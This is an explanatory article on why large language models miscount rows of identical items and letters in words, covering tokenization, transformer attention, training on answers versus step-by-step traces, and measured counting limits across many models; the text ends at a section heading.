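# Why language models miscount: counting, stateful algorithms and learning procedures from examples

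## Counting a row of asterisks: the task and the machine

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by continuing whatever text it has received. When a user shows a model a row of asterisks and asks how many there are, it answers correctly if the row is short but incorrectly past some length, which differs from model to model. Yet the same model can explain how to count, and on request it will write a short program that counts the row correctly.

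Other symbols would work as well as asterisks. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used rows of the letter "a" separated by a comma and a space. They tested 205 models, and none whose limit they could establish counted reliably past 627 items, whereas a person with a pencil could go on indefinitely.

### The procedure, run by hand

Here is a row of twelve:

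```
************
```

A person counting it starts from a total of 0, puts the pencil on the leftmost asterisk and adds 1, moves to the next and adds 1 again, and stops when the row runs out. The total passes through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, and its last value is the answer. Written in the programming language Python, the whole thing takes four lines:

```
total = 0
for item in row:
    total = total + 1
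print(total)
```

A procedure's state is whatever it has to remember from one step to the next. Here the state is the running total and the current place in the row. The pencil point marks the place, so people hardly notice they are keeping track of it. The update rule turns the old state into the new one by adding 1 to the total and moving one place to the right. The stopping rule ends the run when no asterisk remains. Any of these can go wrong without the others. Someone may forget the total, skip an asterisk, or take one step too many, and an answer of 11 or 13 doesn't show which mistake they made.

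Computer scientists call an algorithm stateful when each step updates a state that the next step needs. Long multiplication is stateful because of the carries, and so is following a ball under three cups while somebody swaps them. One of the simplest cases is a light switch, which is on or off after a series of flips depending on whether the number of flips was odd or even, a property called parity. Giving the correct state after a series of updates is called state tracking, and counting is a state-tracking task in which every update is the same. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan, Dar and colleagues, 2024) treats counting as a building block for other algorithms and as harder than finding a single item in a text. A reader looking for a name in a document needs only the line where it occurs, but a reader counting the row of twelve asterisks needs all of them, because removing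 any one changes the answer.

The ones in a count can be added in any order and grouping. Two people can count six asterisks each and add their totals. If enough people add pairs at the same time, twelve ones become six twos, then three fours, then an eight and a four, then 12, which takes four rounds of additions instead of twelve single steps. So a machine that does many things at once might still get the exact total without going through the row from left to right.

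### Reciting numbers and totalling items

People use the word "counting" for both reciting, such as writing out the numbers from 1 to 100, and totalling, such as finding how many asterisks a row contains. The two make very different demands on memory.

To recite the numbers up to 100, a program needs no memory beyond the text in front of it. The last number written is the state, so after 46 the program writes 47, regardless of what came earlier. The request gives the stopping point, 100.

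The row offers no such help with counting, because the fifth asterisk is the same character as the ninth. As Dai and Fan put it, every item adds to the total but no item records it. Notes are also of limited help. Suppose a model has reached the seventh asterisk and written "7". To continue, it has to find the eighth, which differs from its neighbours only in having seven asterisks before it, so finding it already takes a count. If the row were a list of different names, the note "7, Martha" would be enough, because a reader could search for Martha and go on from there.

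If that is right, models should do better on long tasks when they can write down the running value and find it again. Dai and Fan tested this with three models on tasks such as pointer chains, where each entry gives the entry to look up next. The models handled loads up to several times the longest row they could count. The sample is small, but the result suggests that length alone doesn't explain why models miscount.

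Psychologists who study how children learn to count make a similar distinction. A small child can recite the number words without yet grasping that adding one object always means moving to the next word in the list. That inference lets the child use the memorised list to find out how many objects there are.

### From asterisks to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers, not the characters. The simplest tokenizers use one token per character. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial, starts from one whose vocabulary is the 65 different characters in a collection of Shakespeare's text. With a tokenizer like that, a row of twelve asterisks would be twelve tokens, provided the asterisk was in the vocabulary.

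Commercial models use larger vocabularies. Their makers build these by running an algorithm over a great deal of text. The algorithm merges strings that often occur together, so common words and word parts become single tokens. A token covers about four characters of English on average, so the model has far fewer items to process. Rows of asterisks are also common in text, so the algorithm merges them too.

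A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Tokenization fun*, listed the longest tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, and another list in the thread covers its successor GPT-4o. Both contain tokens made of nothing but asterisks. The listings give this picture for some rows of different lengths:

| Asterisks in the row | Tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer | Tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer |
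|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 72 | 1 | 1 |
| 78 | 2 or more | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 96 | 2 or more | 1 |

A row of 70 thus takes more tokens than a row of 72, and rows of 64 and 80 take the same number. GPT-4's vocabulary also has a single token for a row of 32, and it has separate tokens for rows that follow a space, so 64 asterisks with a space in front are a different token from 64 without one. The tokenizer determines how a short row like the twelve above is split. OpenAI's guide to its tokenizer software, *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, shows that several OpenAI vocabularies split the same string differently.

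GPT-4 receives a row of 64 asterisks as the number 4169 and a row of 72 as 5713. These numbers are positions in a list of tokens, and they don't show that the second row is eight asterisks longer. The model has to have learned the length of each token from its training text, much as it has to learn the spelling of a word it receives as one token before it can count the letters. This makes unbroken rows harder to count, but it can hardly be the whole explanation. Dai and Fan put separators between their letters and defined the right answer as the number of items, regardless of the number of tokens, and the models still miscounted.

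### What a transformer does with the tokens

Most language models are transformers, networks that process all their input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Only a few features of this design affect counting.

The network begins by exchanging each token number for a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which it looks up in a table. This vector is the token's embedding, and its length is the embedding dimension. A worked example from AI Engineer uses embeddings of just two numbers. Token 2 has the vector [1, −1] and token 7 has [0, 2], so the input 2, 7, 2 becomes

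[1, −1], [0, 2], [1, −1].

A repeated token gets the same vector each time it appears. The copies can differ only once the model adds information about position and context. Transformers use a positional encoding to mark each token's place in the sequence. In a row of identical tokens, this encoding is the only thing that distinguishes one from another.

Then come the layers, and in each of them the main operation is attention. Every position computes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. If the vectors are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the result at position i is

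a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ,

where the weights a₁ to aᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The network works out the weights afresh for each input by comparing the vectors at the two positions concerned. In the example, if the third position gives equal weight to all three vectors, it obtains [2/3, 0]. If it puts nearly all its weight on the middle one, it obtains something close to [0, 2], which amounts to looking that token up. Attention is therefore well suited to finding things. It sits less easily with counting, because the average of identical vectors is that same vector however many of them there are. After attention, each layer passes the vector at every position through a small further network, which handles the positions separately, and hands the results to the layer above.

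A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. According to the forum thread, every number up to 999 is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary. When such a model answers "12" straight away, it has to compute the total in one forward pass.

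Counting a longer row by hand takes more steps, but a forward pass has as many layers for a row of twelve asterisks as for a row of twelve thousand. Within a layer, all positions are computed at the same time, so none can use its neighbour's result from that layer. IBM Research's *The quest to teach LLMs how to count* gives this as the reason that tasks with a sequential state are hard for transformers. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, go further and conclude that transformers cannot count at all by internal computation alone.

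That claim is too strong if taken literally. Dai and Fan's measurements include models that answer at once, with no written steps, and several of these return exact totals for rows of dozens of items. Adding in groups also means that a total does not need one layer per asterisk. The argument from fixed depth is stronger for rows of unlimited length, and proofs about particular networks are needed to establish how much it rules out at ordinary lengths.

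A model can get around the limit on layers by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps it produces as text before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the number of passes can grow with the length of the problem. Zhang, Cao and You describe this as extending the reasoning from the network's internal vectors into the text. If the model writes "1, 2, 3" as it goes along a row, attention can look up the running total in the text. But the text doesn't record the other half of the state, the model's place in the row, unless the model finds some way to mark it.

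### Answers and traces

The numbers inside the network, its parameters, come from training, whose basic form is next-token prediction. Training software feeds the network an enormous amount of text and, at every position, checks the probability p the network gave to the token that follows. The penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times. Developers add further stages afterwards, some of which reward right answers. Next-token prediction itself scores only the next token, so a network that predicts it with a lucky rule of thumb scores as well as one that counts.

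So a good deal depends on what the text contains. Take two ways of recording the same fact. The first is an input-answer pair: the row of twelve asterisks, followed by "12". The other is an execution trace, which writes the state after every step:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Answer: 12.

The trace contains twelve applications of the update rule, and each is a separate prediction on which training can correct the network. It also shows the stopping rule once, when the numbers end because the asterisks do. The pair shows neither rule, and is equally consistent with adding 1 per asterisk, judging by the rough width of the row, or using a table of memorised rows and their lengths. More pairs rule out more of these alternatives, but a table can always fit a new pair by adding a line. For a row of 64 that arrives as one token, the pair is just "token 4169 goes with 64", a fact that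 can be memorised without any procedure. Researchers call training on inputs and final answers outcome supervision, and training that also shows the correct intermediate steps process supervision. The difference also appears in multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes work in which models that had standard training got fewer than one in a hundred four-digit products right.

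Ordinary text probably contains few full traces, because people who write about counting have no reason to spell out every step when readers can fill in the rest. In a blog post, *Chatbots will never count to 100, not really*, Andrew (2026) retells an exchange in which a user threatened to cancel his subscription if ChatGPT skipped a single number between zero and one hundred. ChatGPT counted to ten and then added "and so on all the way up to one hundred". Andrew guesses that the training text holds thousands of sentences in which somebody starts counting "one, two, three, and so on", and that the chatbot was continuing in the same manner. The guess concerns a single exchange, in which the chatbot failed at reciting numbers with the state in plain view, but it fits how people write.

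In the tokenizer listings, many of the long asterisk tokens begin with a slash or end with a slash and a line break. These marks open and close comments in several programming languages, and the rows are borders that programmers draw around their notes. A string gets its own token by being common, so a model's training text must have contained a great many long rows of asterisks. Hardly any of them can have had a number attached, because programmers rarely count the asterisks in a border.

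Pairs are probably more common than traces, if only because people often write "there were twelve of them" and rarely write out running totals. But the twelve objects seldom appear in the text beside such a sentence. Ordinary text contains many lists of numbers in order, descriptions of how to count, and programs that count. A model trained on it might well be able to recite the numbers, explain counting and write a counting program while having seen very few rows next to their totals.

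### Four questions

When a model miscounts a row of asterisks, people tend to ask why it "can't count", a phrase that covers at least four different questions.

- Can the network represent the procedure? That is, does any setting of its parameters make it return the right total for every row up to a given length?
- If such a setting exists, does training find it, or does it settle on something that works only for the rows in the training text?
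- What does finding it cost in data, and how quickly does the cost rise as the rows get longer?
- Does the model execute the procedure? It may be able to describe counting and write the program, and still not carry out the steps on the row it has been given.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. An engineer might set a network's parameters by hand so that it counts perfectly, yet training might never come near that setting, or might need more examples than anyone could collect. The remedies also differ. A network that cannot represent a counter needs a different design or somewhere to write intermediate results, and more examples would not help. A model that has the procedure but does not run it may need only the four-line program above.

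Much of the argument about whether language models can count arises because people use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. A chatbot's miscount of a hundred asterisks doesn't prove that transformers can't count, and a proof that some transformer can count to a million is no reason to trust the chatbot's total.

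## How far current models count before they go wrong

Many people first heard that language models miscount through the word "strawberry". In 2024, users noticed that leading chatbots often miscounted its three r's. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users shared answers in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two.

The popular explanation is that the model doesn't receive words as letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) points out that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each token, and these numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain. To answer correctly, it has to have learned that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two, and then add them. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) explains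 the same difficulty with "str" as the first token, but its counts for the three tokens mistakenly add up to four.

The strawberry question has since become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the plain question correctly but still made mistakes on small variations. Gemini failed when the question included an extra r in the spelling and a stray parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence from January 2026 that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The paper's examples are a few hand-picked failures, so they show that such errors still happen but not how often.

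### What tokens explain

There is good evidence that tokens make spelling hard to learn. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of about ten million parameters on 19 artificial text-editing tasks, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None of the tasks involved counting. The networks failed at the letter tasks for a long stretch of training, then learned them quite suddenly, and this happened later with larger vocabularies. The researchers think the training text holds very little information about spelling because writers almost never mention which letters a word contains, since readers can see them. When they added a small module that gave the network the letters of each token, it learned the tasks early regardless of vocabulary size.

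Full-size models eventually learn the spelling of their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) traces this knowledge to the middle and higher layers, where the network rebuilds the letters. The model has to recover the letters that the tokeniser hides before it can count them. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, call tokenisation a key factor behind the strawberry failures.

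Counting letters requires both knowing which letters a word contains and adding them up, and an experiment by Fu and colleagues helps to separate the two. They gave eight models from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI 10,000 words and asked how many times each letter appeared in each word. GPT-4o did best but still made at least one mistake in 17% of the words. Most of the others made mistakes in more than half.

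Fu and colleagues found that errors were most strongly related to the number of repeated letters in a word and only weakly related to the number of tokens. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities are unrelated. The correlation with errors was 0.45 to 0.72 for repeated letters, 0.14 to 0.30 for tokens, and close to zero for how common the word is, in every model. The models rarely listed a letter that was not in the word, and they usually got a letter right if it occurred once, but they made more errors on letters that occurred more than once.

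Fu and colleagues then looked only at letters that occur exactly twice. Sometimes both copies are in one token, like the r's in "berry", and sometimes they are in separate tokens. If a model's only problem were that it hadn't learned that "berry" has two r's, it should do better when the copies are in separate tokens, because it is good at detecting single letters. The error rates were about the same, which suggests the models found the letters but failed to add them up. Some of the correlation with repeated letters may come from the scoring, since one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong and longer words have more letters to get wrong. The comparison of letters that occur twice doesn't have this problem.

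In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in a word, using 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the others between 27% and 61%. To get around the usual tokenisation, they put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a further test gave the models each word as single-letter tokens. Neither change brought a noticeable improvement, and some models got worse. When film reviews were spelled out letter by letter, the models could still judge whether the reviewer liked the film almost as well as from ordinary text. Counting accuracy dropped once words grew past about ten letters. *CharBench* (2025), a suite of tests that includes letter counting, likewise found that performance is less closely related to tokenisation than to other properties.

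Xu and Ma's experiment supports a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that tokenisation is not the cause. A model trained on merged tokens has had little practice with rows of single letters, so giving it the letters at test time doesn't undo the effect of that training.

### Teaching ChatGPT to count r's

Conde and colleagues tried giving a model the practice it lacks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They took 7,790 English words, paired each with its number of r's, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs and tested it on 7,790 other words. They repeated this for the letters a and m, and tried every resulting model on all three letters. These are the percentages of words each model got wrong:

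| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as released | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples nearly eliminated errors on the letter they covered, so the tokenizer is not a permanent obstacle. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token has. That can't be the full explanation, because the model fine-tuned on r also became much better at counting m's. But it hardly improved at counting a's, which a general procedure for counting letters would also handle. Xu and Ma saw something similar with Meta's Llama 3. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy at counting a given letter from 34.6% to 70.4%, but lowered its accuracy at counting how many different letters a word has from 57.8% to 35.0%.

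Tokenization therefore explains why models start out without information about spelling and why questions about letters are harder than they look. It doesn't explain why a model that can find a letter when it occurs once has trouble when it occurs twice. It also does little to explain why models miscount rows of separate, identical items, since that task involves no spelling.

### Counting capacity

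Dai and Fan measured how far models can count in such rows, using the letter a separated by commas. They prompt the model to count exactly and return only one integer, without access to tools. A program tests each length once, starting at one item and adding one each time, up to a maximum of 3,000. Only an exact answer is marked correct. A reply without a number is marked wrong, including one that runs past 8,192 tokens before giving a number.

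Dai and Fan rejected the simplest summary of such a record, the length at which the model first goes wrong, because the first error is usually an isolated mistake. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model answered correctly again at some greater length. The first error also comes earlier when more lengths are tested, whatever the model's ability.

They defined counting capacity instead as the length up to which the model returns the exact count more often than not. To find it they fit two success rates to the record, one for all lengths up to a boundary and one for all lengths beyond it, and they require the first rate to be above one half and the second below. For a boundary after the *k*th of *n* lengths, with *c*₁ right answers before it and *c*₂ after it, the rates are *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*), and the fit is

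ℓ(*k*) = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂).

This is the logarithm of the probability of getting exactly that record if the two rates were the true ones. The capacity is the *k* that makes it largest.

Suppose a model gets rows of 1 to 8 items right, except for an error at 6, and rows of 9 to 12 wrong. With the boundary at 8, the rates are 7/8 and 0, and ℓ is −3.0. With the boundary at 5, just before the first error, the rates are 1 and 2/7, and ℓ is −4.2. No other boundary gives a higher ℓ than 8 does, so the capacity is 8, although the first error came at 6. The method also checks whether there is a boundary at all. Using two rates must raise ℓ by more than ln *n* over a single rate for the whole record, and ln *n* is 2.5 for twelve lengths. A single rate of 7/12 gives −8.2, so the gain is 5.1 and the method accepts the boundary.

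Without the requirement about one half, the method would put a boundary between a perfect stretch and one where the model is still right 95% of the time, which is a small loss of reliability and hardly a limit on counting. Exact scoring also guards against lucky estimates. Dai and Fan calculate that a model with no real count, picking at random among four plausible numbers at every length, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

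### Fifty items

Dai and Fan made 296 measurements of the 205 models because they tested many of them twice, with reasoning mode on and off. In reasoning mode, a model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In 256 measurements, wrong answers established the limit. In most of the others, the model ran out of output tokens first, so the result is only a lower bound. The median capacity was 50 items.

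Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, counted furthest, reaching 627 with reasoning on. No model came near the ceiling of 3,000. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 317 and GPT-5 101. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost count after 51 items with reasoning on and 54 with it off. The smallest Llama model in the set lost count after two. The catalogue runs to about August 2026, so it leaves out later models.

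Meanwhile developers have greatly enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Dai and Fan grouped the 256 measurements by the year of the model's release:

| Release year | Models | Median capacity (items) | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

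Context windows have grown much faster than the length of row a model can count. From 2023 to 2026 the median window grew about 80-fold, while the median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold. The 2023 medians come from only four models. If the comparison starts in 2024, the window grew about eightfold and capacity doubled. The median model loses count after filling 0.045% of its window.

Newer models are not always better at counting. Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of about 620, but Opus 4.7 managed fewer than 160, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 stayed between 109 and 179. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 even though counting capacity fell. Anthropic charged the same price for all three models, which Dai and Fan take as a sign that it had not swapped in a smaller one.

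Small differences between two models mean little. Dai and Fan rescanned ten models, five times each, around the boundary where each model starts to fail. For the nine whose providers don't let users set the temperature (which controls randomness in choosing tokens), the boundary varied by 0.7% to 6%. Scans that start from short rows vary more. Claude Sonnet 5's boundary was 89 in the first such scan and 64 in the second, and the researchers don't interpret gaps of 20% or 30%. Boundaries in the catalogue range from 2 to 627, so noise of that size doesn't change the overall pattern.

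### The shape of the failure

As rows get longer, a model's accuracy tends to drop abruptly rather than gradually. Claude Fable 5 was right at all but a few lengths up to 317. With five scans pooled and smoothed, its accuracy was still 80% at 313 items but had dropped to 20% by 345. GPT-5 had the same drop between 98 and 107 items. The drop typically spanned a tenth of a model's capacity, though GPT-5.6 Sol's was more gradual, taking 41 items on a capacity of 96.

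Exact scoring may make the fall in accuracy look steeper than the loss of information, because a count that is off by one scores the same as a blank. Many wrong answers are off by a constant. Besides small slips of one to five items, the most common errors in long rows are exactly 100 too many or too few, or 50 too few, and the most common offsets differ between vendors. Other answers miss by more than ten and are round numbers, mostly regardless of the length of the row.

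Gemini 3.7 Flash shows the first pattern clearly. In one scan it made 47 errors past its boundary, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan thought the model might have the right total but drop a digit when writing it down, so they asked for the answer in words and then as four separate digits. The errors persisted. In words, 31 of 62 errors were 100 too low, including a row of 297 that the model counted as "one hundred ninety-seven". In separate digits, 42 of 58 were. When they asked for only the last digit of the count, the model got it right 233 times out of 240, for rows of up to 479 items.

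Gemini 3.7 Flash had lost a whole hundred and kept the units. A person who counts in blocks and forgets one makes the same kind of mistake, but whether the model works that way is a guess. The model also writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the hundred may have been lost there. None of the models in this test that answer without a chain of thought could count far enough to make hundred-item errors. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 26B, was often exactly ten short.

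Beyond the boundary, the models also began to fail to follow the instruction to return a single number. Across all scans, 8.6% of replies broke this instruction, concentrated at lengths the model could no longer count. Over half of these replies hit the output limit. In others, the model copied the row back, started counting in its reply, or wrapped the number in code.

Two different models never fail at the same lengths with the same answers, so a model's errors can identify it. Dai and Fan used this to test a company that resold access to well-known models. The eight models it sold under Claude names each had a capacity of 460 to 480, made errors at the same lengths and gave identical answers at nearly all of the 210 lengths tested. The real models with those names have capacities from 92 to 622. The models sold under GPT and Grok names all behaved like one small OpenAI model. The operator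 later confirmed that a single Claude model was behind all the Claude names and that the small OpenAI model was behind the others.

### Changing the letter or the comma

A procedure that starts at zero and adds 1 per item should not care what the items are. The models do care. Dai and Fan repeated the scans with other letters, Greek and Chinese characters and other separators, eleven combinations in all, on 16 models. Here are the capacities of six of them under four of the combinations:

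| Model | a, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 5 can count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. The same change removes almost nine tenths of Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity and doesn't affect Gemini 3.7 Flash. Something about the symbols matters more than how many tokens they produce, although token count is the popular explanation for why long rows are hard. In one model Dai and Fan examined, the section sign adds a tenth of a token per item and removes three quarters of the capacity. Across all 176 scans, tokens per item account for about 1% of the variation within a model,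 though the figure was 20% for six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Dai and Fan ran on their own machines.

Despite these swings, the models keep roughly the same order under every combination. Dai and Fan attributed 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity to the model, 6% to the choice of symbols, and 18% to the interaction of the two together with noise. The 77% has a wide margin, from 50% to 88%, and it depends on which models are compared. It is high here because the 16 models differ greatly in capacity. The six open-weight models are much closer together, with the highest capacity no more than three times the lowest, and there the choice of model explains only 39% of the variation, against 30% for the symbols.

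A statement like "GPT-4.1 can count to 55" therefore applies only to the letter a separated by commas. With b instead, GPT-4.1 counted to 101. The eleven combinations did not include a row of asterisks, so the published figures give only a rough idea of the length at which a model will miscount asterisks.

### Counting and longer work

These limits look odd beside what AI systems do elsewhere. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) contrasts automated theorem proving and the discovery of new mathematical conjectures with striking errors in counting the words in a sentence. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, at 719 minutes, or about twelve hours. The same model lost count of a row of the letter "a" a little past 620.

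Dai and Fan suspect that counting and completing long tasks are related abilities, because a long task, like a count, may require a model to keep track of something that changes at every step and that no single place in the text records. They compared counting capacity with 66 public benchmarks, and the METR horizon stood out. Better models tend to be better at everything, so they adjusted for general capability using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. After the adjustment, counting capacity and the METR horizon had a correlation of 0.74 across 24 models. Two other benchmarks had looked just as closely related to counting capacity, but their correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.30. The correlation was weak even before the adjustment for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields (0.24), and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems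 (0.31).

Their own reservations are considerable:

- The relation turned up in a search through many benchmarks, where something is likely to stand out by chance. It survives a standard correction for that, but it still rests on 24 models.
- Adding counting capacity to the Epoch index seemed to improve predictions of the horizon. On resampling the models, the gain ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.
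- Agents that do long tasks keep written notes, so it is unclear why an ability to keep a count without notes should predict how they do.
- None of this shows that a model must count well to work well, or that it will work well if it does.

The individual models are also a reason not to read too much into the relationship between counting capacity and time horizon. Claude Opus 4 has the highest capacity in the catalogue and a horizon of 100 minutes, while GPT-5.2 counts to only 152 and has a horizon of 352 minutes. Across four Opus releases, the horizon grew about sevenfold while capacity stayed near 600. METR's list does not include the later Opus models, whose capacity fell sharply.

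Dai and Fan ran a more direct test, using a state with no number in it. They put four coloured objects in four places, described a series of swaps and asked where one of the objects ended up. With reasoning off, the models that counted further also tended to follow more swaps, with a correlation of 0.66 over 22 models. They could typically follow about a tenth as many swaps as the number of items they could count. Past that limit, they still reported the last swap correctly 89% of the time, and they answered the question correctly 96% of the time if the prompt stated where everything was. When they had to follow the objects themselves, they were right 20% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. So the models could read the swaps but failed to apply them. The link with counting is less firm, since the correlation drops to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models.

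The researchers also made two models count while doing a second task. If both tasks used the same limited resource, counting should get worse. In early single scans, applying a rule to a row of digits appeared to cut both models' capacity by around a third, but the effect vanished when the researchers repeated each scan five times. The only clear drop was in Claude Sonnet 5, which counted to about 95 by itself but only to between 62 and 64 in all five scans while it was also following a chain of pointers, which it did without a mistake. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a smaller drop with a grid puzzle, barely distinguishable from the effect of a longer prompt. Dai and Fan acknowledge that this is thin support for a shared resource.

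### Counting when told to

The prompts in all of these scans require an exact count. Hou and colleagues tested whether models would count without being told to, using GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In the naming task, the model had to give the number of letters or words in a string, such as "table" repeated nine times. In the production task, it had to write a letter or word a given number of times. The numbers ran from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, and each word was a single token.

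Each model worked under four sets of instructions. The first told it to count explicitly, using numbers or other marks. The second allowed it to count only "in its mind", without visible marks. The third forbade counting, and the fourth did not mention it. When told to count with marks, the proprietary models did best, and the open models also did well at producing a row of the right length. Even then, accuracy was considerably lower in the naming task, which fits the point that a written number helps little when nothing ties it to an item already on the page.

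When the instructions didn't mention counting, none of the five models counted systematically. Their answers were often wrong, though those of the GPT and Gemini models were fairly close. Hou and colleagues compare this to the rough sense of quantity that lets many animals tell that one group is larger than another without knowing exact numbers. Llama tended to give too low a number when it named a quantity and to write too many items when it produced one. The models generally did better with words than with letters, which the researchers attribute to tokenization, because a tokenizer may merge a run of letters but never merges the words they chose.

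Models were slightly more accurate when told they could count mentally than when given no instruction. This condition is also the closest to Dai and Fan's prompt, which demands a count and allows only the number in the reply. The two studies otherwise seem to disagree, since Dai and Fan find near-perfect counting up to a limit, while Hou and colleagues find that models mostly estimate. This is probably partly because they tested different ranges of lengths. Dai and Fan put GPT-4.1's limit at 54 and the Llama model's at 27, so most of the numbers Hou and colleagues used are above the Llama model's limit, and half are above GPT-4.1's. In their tests, the Llama model's average accuracy was about 24%, roughly what one would expect if it got 10 and 20 right and little else.

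## Can a fixed network represent a counter?

The median model in Dai and Fan's catalogue stopped counting correctly after fifty items. Perhaps no transformer of its size could do better, whatever its training. To find out, researchers ask what a network of a given design could compute if they could choose all its parameters directly instead of training it. A network represents a function if some setting of its parameters makes it compute that function.

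A fixed network keeps the same number of layers, embedding dimension and numerical precision however long the row gets. If it answers with a single token, it can't count rows of every length, because it can give only as many answers as its vocabulary has tokens. The more important question is how long a row it can count, and whether that limit is anywhere near fifty.

### What averaging throws away

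In a row of asterisks, every token arrives as the same vector v, and attention weights add up to 1. Without a positional encoding, the last position therefore computes

a₁v + a₂v + … + aₙv = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)v = v

for twelve asterisks and for twelve thousand. More layers don't help, because each layer again receives identical vectors.

An appendix to *When Can Transformers Count to n?* shows that, for any input, a network without positional signals gives the same output when the whole input is repeated, although every count has doubled. Proportions stay the same, so such a network could still work out that half the symbols are ones.

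The length therefore has to come from something other than the asterisks' own vectors, such as their positions. If a row occupies positions 8 to 19, it has 19 − 8 + 1 = 12 asterisks, and a network that can read both positions exactly can do this subtraction. This works for an unbroken row but not for the r's scattered through a sentence. The two positions are also harder to read when the positional encoding records the distance between tokens rather than their absolute places, as many do.

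The other source is a token that isn't an asterisk, such as the marker that many models place at the start of the text. If the last position spreads its attention evenly over this marker and n asterisks, the marker gets a share of 1/(n + 1). A later layer can recover n from that share, but it has to tell the shares for neighbouring rows apart:

| Asterisks n | Share for n | Share for n + 1 | Difference |
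|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0833 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.00990 | 0.00980 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.000998 | 0.000001 |

The difference between the shares of neighbouring rows shrinks with the square of the length. Computers store small and large numbers with about the same relative accuracy, so the relative difference, about 1/n, matters more. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits, a little over two decimal ones. In that format, rows of up to 189 asterisks all get different shares, but the shares for 189 and 190 asterisks both round to 0.00525, and beyond that more and more neighbouring rows coincide. A 32-bit format would move the first collision into the millions. A network could also spread the count over several attention operations, so 189 is the limit only for this method in this format. It shows roughly where precision starts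 to matter, well past fifty asterisks.

### Long rows that look alike

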